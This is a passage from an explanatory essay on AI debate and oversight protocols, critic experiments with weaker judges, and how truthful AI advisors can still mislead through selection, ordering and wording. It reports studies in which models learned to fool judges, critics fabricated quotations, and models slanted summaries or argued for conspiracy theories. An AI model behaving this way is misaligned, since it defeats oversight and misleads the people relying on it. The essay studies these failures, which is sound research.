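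Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, offer a simpler protocol. The first debater splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The second debater can win immediately by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The second debater does not need to know which answers are false.

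If ρ is at most 4 at each of three levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false conclusion, and 191 debates have at least a 95% chance of exposing it. With 99 subclaims at every split, the complete tree would have 970,299 claims at the bottom. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for every individual question, and each debater does best by playing honestly whatever the other does.

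Li and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best possible. If the protocol can consult human judgement but not examine how people reach it, the number of judgements it needs grows at least in proportion to ρ raised to the power of the number of levels. For three levels of "50 of the 99", that is on the order of 125,000 judgements. Cleverer debate rules of this kind cannot make an argument that depends on every detail easy to check, much as Barnes and Christiano had suspected.

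### Do critics help weaker judges?

Most experiments on debate don't split questions. One model offers a solution, another criticises it, and a weaker judge decides. These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and may keep explaining it to the judge.

Early results on debate were mixed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, recount that one- and two-turn debates between people did not significantly help human judges answer questions about long texts in a 2022 study. A 2023 experiment found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), debate mostly did better than consultancy in later experiments when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time.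 In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training models to debate.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Debate clearly helped, though the judges still misjudged about 30% of the claims.

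*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on visual logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming. The judge was a weaker model from the same family as the debaters. The first three columns of figures below show the judge's score from 0 to 1, which averages how well it recognised right solutions and how well it recognised wrong ones. The last column compares accuracy in debate with accuracy in full consultancy.

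| Task | Debaters / judge | Judge reads only the solution | Full consultancy | Full debate | Accuracy gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
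| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 (not significant) |

The comparison with consultancy makes debate look somewhat better than it is. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored no better with a debate than when it read the solution alone, and the smallest Qwen judge scored worse. A lone consultant's further explanations had made these judges too willing to agree. Debate mainly reversed that effect, and did so only partly for the Qwen judge. On the logic puzzles and the stronger Qwen pair's programming tasks, debate beat both consultancy and reading the solution alone by a wide margin.

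The judges also relied heavily on the critic. For the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it got right) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. A pharmacologist who behaved like this would be trusting the critic instead of the advisor. Rebuttals added almost nothing to the critic's first statement. A commenter objected that the debate was not truly adversarial because the critic was free to agree with the solution. We can therefore learn little from these results about an advisor and a critic that are both trying to win.

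Kenton and colleagues trained such opponents on mathematics problems, using a judge weaker than the model being trained. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% when the judge alone set the reward, 74.7% with a critic, and 77.3% when the reward depended on the true answers. The critic made a larger difference later in training. Without one, the model learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell, whereas with one its accuracy held up for much longer. Partway through training without a critic, about 90% of the model's solutions included remarks written as if they came from the judge or the critic.

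The critic learned to manipulate the judge too. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. Letting the model rebut the critic then raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with a stronger judge and no rebuttals. A word limit may keep a critic from overwhelming the judge, but it may also leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

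People who use the finished model normally see only its first answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that the critic's purpose is to make the training reward more accurate. As with amplification, the pharmacologist would have no argument to check unless someone ran a debate on her question.

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) imitated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many replies and selecting those the judge preferred. Across 28 programming, logic and formal-proof questions, adding a critic generally improved accuracy, but selecting the critic's most persuasive replies made no clear difference. On the formal proofs, adding a round of rebuttal made the model win more often but give fewer correct answers.

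Judges who begin with a false belief are harder to help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested AI judges that held mistaken beliefs about the topic. In these tests, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. GPT-5.2's drop fits Irving and colleagues' worry about belief bias.

### When the parts lose touch with the question

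In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, as the prover and estimator in a version of prover-estimator debate. The prover had to split claims about the answers to questions on long passages, and GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the smallest claims in place of a human.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly below zero. In a sample debate, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the next was not directly related to the first. A correct verdict on such a subclaim would not help answer the question. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

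Guan and Hou argue that rewards that favour honesty in theory do not necessarily teach it in practice. That may be true, but their models were so small and their debates so shallow that the result could also be due to a lack of ability. They do not regard the result as a refutation, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. Larger models would probably write more relevant subclaims, but the experiment shows that rewarding a model for winning is not enough to keep its subclaims tied to the main claim.

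Requiring an argument in small steps can also lower accuracy. Kenton and colleagues had a model without a critic write its solutions in numbered steps of limited length. Its accuracy peaked lower than when the same model wrote freely, and then fell quickly. They suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics. An advisor might similarly give a worse answer if it has to make that answer easy to check.

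### Questions that may not divide

Some researchers expect that much of what an advisor knows can be supported by an argument whose every step a person can understand, even if the whole argument is very long. Barnes and Christiano found this plausible, but also argued that experts are often justified in being 90% confident in a conclusion that they could not prove to a layperson to the same standard in a reasonable time. An expert's concepts make the argument short, and she may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than any simpler argument.

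Judging a whole plan seems hard to split into subquestions. An advisor might predict that a clinical trial will fail, because it resembles hundreds of earlier failures. If a pharmacologist asks separately about the dose, the choice of patients and the length of the trial, each may look reasonable, because the problem is how they combine. She could add subquestions about the combinations, but she would have to know which ones matter, and ten features form 45 pairs.

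Splitting a question is even less of a help in checking an answer that depends on a new concept. The eighteenth-century chemist can come to doubt phlogiston by weighing burnt metal, but to accept oxygen as the better explanation, the chemist has to see how it accounts for many observations at once. Separate questions about each observation could inform that judgement, but the chemist would still have to make it.

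Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a reasonable reply to some of this. They argue that the argument in a debate doesn't have to follow the reasoning that led the advisor to its answer, and that one stable argument is enough. Like Chen, Kalai and Xi, they also say that conclusions based on human judgement should survive a few errors. For the trial, the advisor could cite its record instead of giving its reasons. If it had been right on 90 of the last 99 trials, a few errors in that record would hardly matter.

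The advisor's record would be a good argument for trusting its prediction about a similar trial, but a weaker one for a new kind of drug, because people can only score the advisor on trials whose results they know. A conclusion can also be true even if the argument for it is fragile, so a protocol that rejects every fragile argument may be safe but still discard the advice people most wanted from a superhuman advisor. Nobody knows how much of that advice the advisor could support with a stable argument.

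An experiment could measure this with clinical trials that finished after the advisor's training. The experimenters would know the results and pick trials whose outcomes experienced specialists had predicted well without being able to explain their predictions fully. Well-trained judges from other fields would assess predictions under three conditions: with no argument, with a critic, and with a debate that splits the prediction into subclaims. Some provers would defend true predictions, and equally able ones would defend false predictions with deliberately obfuscated arguments.

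The experimenters should count separately how many true predictions the judges reject and how many false ones they accept. If splitting let judges accept most of the true predictions and reject the obfuscated false ones, whole-plan judgements would be easier to divide than they look. If judges rejected both, the protocol would be safe but of little use for such questions, as Barnes and Christiano feared. If they accepted both, splitting would have made the false predictions more convincing without making them checkable, and the pharmacologist would be better off without the argument.

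## Is a true answer enough? Relevance, selection and the asker's decision

Certificates, debate and honesty training are all meant to produce true answers to the question as asked. Even if one of them worked perfectly and the pharmacologist's advisor never said anything false, the advisor would still choose which true things to tell her. She could have it answer only the question she typed, or let it tell her whatever it judged most useful for her purpose.

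### What an answer is worth to a decision

Ruling out a possible answer is enough to make a reply relevant, but people with a decision to make need a stricter measure. Van Rooij (2009), in *Comparing Questions and Answers*, takes one from statistical decision theory. An answer has value only if it changes what the asker does:

value of an answer = expected result of the best action, given the answer − expected result, given the answer, of the action she would have taken without it

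The value of a question is the average value of its possible answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

Suppose the pharmacologist has to treat 100 patients with either A or B. She knows that B would leave 50 of them better off. For A, she considers three states possible:

| State | Probability | Patients better off with A | Patients better off with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cures 90 and is safe | 60% | 90 | 50 |
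| A cures 90 but damages the liver | 20% | 10 | 50 |
| A cures 60 and is safe | 20% | 60 | 50 |

On average A leaves 68 patients better off, so without more information she would choose A. She asks the advisor whether A cures at least 80 patients in 100. It doesn't occur to her to ask about the liver. The possible answers to both questions are:

| Answer | Probability | Expected number better off with A | Her choice | Value of the answer |
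|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A cures at least 80" | 80% | 70 | A | 0 |
| "A cures fewer than 80" | 20% | 60 | A | 0 |
| "A damages the liver" | 20% | 10 | B | 40 |
| "A does not damage the liver" | 80% | 82.5 | A | 0 |

She would choose A whatever the answer to her question, so asking it is worth nothing to her decision. The question about the liver is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8 patients on average. If A damages the liver, the true and relevant reply "A cures at least 80" raises her estimate for A from 68 to 70, and she goes ahead with a treatment that leaves 10 patients better off instead of 50.

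The two questions are equally informative. Each has one answer that is 80% likely and one that is 20% likely, so each resolves 0.72 bits of uncertainty on average. Van Rooij gives an example of a fact that is useful although it resolves none of the uncertainty about which action is right. John wants to go to a party only if Mary comes, which is 50% likely, and he doesn't know whether she would welcome his advances. Staying at home has an expected utility of 4, and going has 3.5. If he learns that she would welcome his advances, the chance that she comes is still 50%, but the expected utility of going rises to 6, so going is now better.

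*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) sets out a theorem that Janina Hosiasson proved in 1931: gathering free information before a decision never makes the expected result worse. According to a related theorem, one question is worth at least as much as another in every possible decision if and only if each complete answer to the first also settles the second. The pharmacologist could therefore protect herself by asking for every effect of A, if she had unlimited time to read the reply. In practice, someone has to decide what to leave out. If the advisor decides, and she doesn't allow for how it chooses, Hosiasson's guarantee no longer applies.

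### Questions the asker has not thought of

The pharmacologist can calculate the value of a question only if she has thought of it. Wilholt (2020), in *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*, describes the ignorance people are aware of as a set of questions that they understand and believe to have answers, but know they can't answer. He calls the rest of their ignorance opaque.

Some opaque ignorance is easy to remedy. An Aristotelian physicist who believed that mayflies have four legs would have understood at once if someone had questioned that belief. But he would have seen no sense in asking what force keeps the planets on their paths, because in his physics the heavenly bodies move in circles by nature. The pharmacologist's ignorance about the liver is like the physicist's ignorance about mayflies, and one sentence from the advisor would remedy it.

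Wilholt builds on the work of Sylvain Bromberger, whose papers on ignorance include *Rational ignorance* (1988). Bromberger described people who are sure that a question has an answer but see a decisive objection to every answer they can think of. Wilholt argues that such questions are especially worth pursuing, because even a tentative answer opens up new questions. People can also fail to realise that they are unable to conceive of the right answer. The astronomer Le Verrier looked for an unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The explanation was general relativity, which nobody had yet formulated, so he could not have included it in any estimate of the search's value.

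Practical value matters too, but Wilholt points out that it belongs to answers, and that people often discover it only once they have the answer, so he doubts that choosing what to research is simply a matter of maximising expected value. This makes van Rooij's measure a poor guide to what to ask in an unfamiliar field. The measure still explains what makes an answer useful, and an advisor that knows more than the asker may be able to apply it when she cannot.

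Wilholt calls it Socratic progress when someone replaces an error, or ignorance a person was unaware of, with a question. He warns that people can also raise questions to replace knowledge with doubt, and suggests that those who want to inform others will want to go on to the answer. By that standard, an advisor that raises a worry about A should also tell the pharmacologist how to settle it.

### The case for replying to her purpose

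People ask questions because they expect that the answerer won't know what they need, or won't mention it unprompted. By asking, they tell the answerer what would help. The better an advisor can predict what would help, the less reason it has to answer the question as worded. It could answer the question the asker would have asked if she had known more, and eventually tell her things before she asks. Similarly, students in a large lecture course ask few questions because they trust the professor to cover what matters.

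Keeping silent about the liver can also sway the pharmacologist's choice. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires, and draw conclusions accordingly. In his example, a man whose car has run out of petrol hears that there is a garage round the corner. He can conclude that, as far as the speaker knows, the garage is open and has petrol to sell. Similarly, a pharmacologist who has explained that she is choosing between A and B, and then hears only that A cures at least 80 patients in 100, can reasonably conclude that the advisor knows of no serious objection to A. The reply is literally true, but it misleads her because she expects the advisor to cooperate.

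However, the asker often knows things the advisor does not. She may already have excluded every patient whose liver is at risk, or she may want the cure rate for a report that has nothing to do with treatment. In either case, an advisor that replaced her question with one it thought was better would waste her time.

### The case for keeping to the question

An advisor that decides what the pharmacologist needs to hear also has more room to steer her. If it may choose any three of ten true facts and put them in any order, it can give 720 different replies, or about 9.5 bits, compared with at most one bit for a yes-or-no answer. Checking that each statement is true would not reduce this freedom.

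She also loses a standard for scoring the advisor. A trial can show whether A cures at least 80 patients in 100, but she must largely judge for herself whether a volunteered fact was the one she most needed. An advisor that seeks approval will volunteer facts she likes to hear.

Van Rooij acknowledges that his measure assumes cooperation, meaning that the asker can safely reveal what she is deciding and the answerer will help as much as it can. He contrasts this with a proposal by Arthur Merin, who treats speakers as opponents trying to win an argument and measures a statement's relevance by how strongly it supports the speaker's conclusion. By Merin's measure, the fact about the liver has negative relevance for an advisor arguing for A, although it is the most valuable fact the pharmacologist could learn. Telling a cooperative advisor about her decision helps it choose what to mention, but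 an advisor arguing for A can use the same information to choose what to omit.

A reasonable compromise is for the advisor to answer her question first and then separately list any facts that might change her decision. She can score the answer and treat the list as leads to check. If she has reason to think the advisor is hostile, she should do without the list, for the reasons behind the low-bandwidth design.

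### How true statements mislead

Suppose there have been ten small trials of A. Each had a 60% chance of a favourable result if A works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Four were favourable and six were unfavourable. The pharmacologist initially thinks it 50% likely that A works. Each favourable result multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5, so all ten results would lower her estimate to 31%.

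An advisor that truthfully reports only the four favourable trials raises her confidence to 84%. If she always took such reports at face value, they could only make her more confident. She could correct for this if she knew that there had been ten trials and that the advisor reports only successes, because she could then infer that the other six failed.

The order of results matters because people don't always read to the end. If the advisor reports all ten trials but starts with three favourable ones, a reader who stops after those three will put the chance that A works at 77%. If it starts with three unfavourable ones, she will put it at 23%.

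*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured how AI models present a fixed set of facts. Each of its 160 scenarios described someone facing a decision and gave three facts in favour and three against, all true within the scenario. A model summarised the facts once neutrally and once in the role of someone whose institution wanted, for example, more customers or students.

The institution's goal hardly affected which facts the 12 model configurations included. Even for Llama 3.1 8B, where the effect was largest, it tilted the selection by the equivalent of one fact in about eleven summaries. It affected the order of the facts more. The six facts form nine pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, and the goal put the favourable fact first in 0.3 to 1.5 more of these pairs on average.

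The most consistent change was in wording, such as describing a cost as "just $8,900". The shift was equivalent to presenting roughly one or two of the six facts more favourably. Reasoning modes did not reliably reduce the distortion. DeepSeek v4 distorted more with thinking on, while Qwen3 32B distorted slightly less.

A reviewer who looked only for false statements and omissions would therefore have found little wrong with these summaries. The study does not show how much the summaries would have changed a reader's mind. The AI judge that rated the wording also had access to the institution's goal, which may have influenced its ratings.

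In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was told to argue for or against it. When the model was free to lie, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When it was told to use only accurate arguments, the increase was 4.6 points. Arguing against the theory was about as effective with that instruction as without it, so the instruction favored the truth.

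Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. About 6% of its claims were still clearly false, so not all of this effect came from true statements. But belief still rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues conclude that the truth of each claim may be weak evidence for the truth of the conclusion it supports.

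Debate does not automatically remove this freedom. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not determine what else the debaters convey to the judge.

### What follow-up questions can recover

In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers recommend questioning AI systems much as people question each other, for example by asking what the system would say if an assumption changed. The pharmacologist could ask what would have to be true for B to be the better choice. A good answer would be "A would have to damage the liver", which she can get without having thought of the liver herself. She can then ask whether A does damage the liver, which leaves an advisor that never lies little room to select what it tells her.

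An evasive advisor could name something far-fetched, such as every patient being allergic to A, so she should ask for the most likely condition that would favour B, and how likely it is. The advisor may also be wrong about what would change its answer. Chater and Myers note that a language model's account of its reasons may have no reliable connection to the process that produced its answer. She can test the account by starting a new conversation, stating the changed assumption as a fact, and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

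Asking for the strongest fact against A works well when a single fact is decisive, as with the liver, but badly when the case against A consists of many small facts. If the advisor has reported the four favourable trials and now adds one unfavourable trial, the pharmacologist's estimate falls only from 84% to 77%, still far above the 31% she would reach from all ten trials. She would do better to ask how many trials there were and how many went each way.

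The experiments on conspiracy theories are somewhat encouraging. After the model had argued for a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the corrections dealt only with false claims, and participants learned that the model had misled them, which someone misled by true statements may never find out.

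When an advisor changes its answer under questioning, the new answer is not always better. Koralus argues in *Why AI still isn't getting into Oxford* that a judgement is sound when taking further questions seriously would not undermine it. He found that Oxford applicants usually corrected a mistake in logic after one relevant follow-up question, whereas the chatbots of the time could change their answers after irrelevant questions too. If the advisor switches from A to B, the pharmacologist should ask which fact made the difference. She can also apply Koralus's test to her own decision, and stop asking when she can't think of another question that would change it.

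She can also put the same question to several advisors. She should look for facts that one advisor mentions and the others leave out, because if they all speak the truth, their answers will never contradict each other and checking for consistency will not help. If each of three advisors independently has a 30% chance of leaving out the liver damage, the chance that all three do is only 2.7%. If they leave it out for a shared reason, the chance is still 30%.

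Using models from different developers may not make the advisors independent. In the experiment by Giannouris and colleagues, all 12 configurations, from four model families, shifted their wording in the institution's favour. The pharmacologist should therefore include advisors that don't take instructions from anyone with an interest in A. She also has to ask an open question, because three literal advisors would all truthfully tell her that A cures at least 80 patients in 100.

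Chater and Myers warn that a capable system could pass all such tests and still be unreliable or be trying to deceive the person asking. Follow-up questions also help only if she understands the replies. If the decisive fact about A involves a kind of harm that medicine has no concept for, an honest advisor could name it as soon as she asked what would favour B. But she couldn't weigh it without an explanation, and the advisor would have to choose which true things to include.
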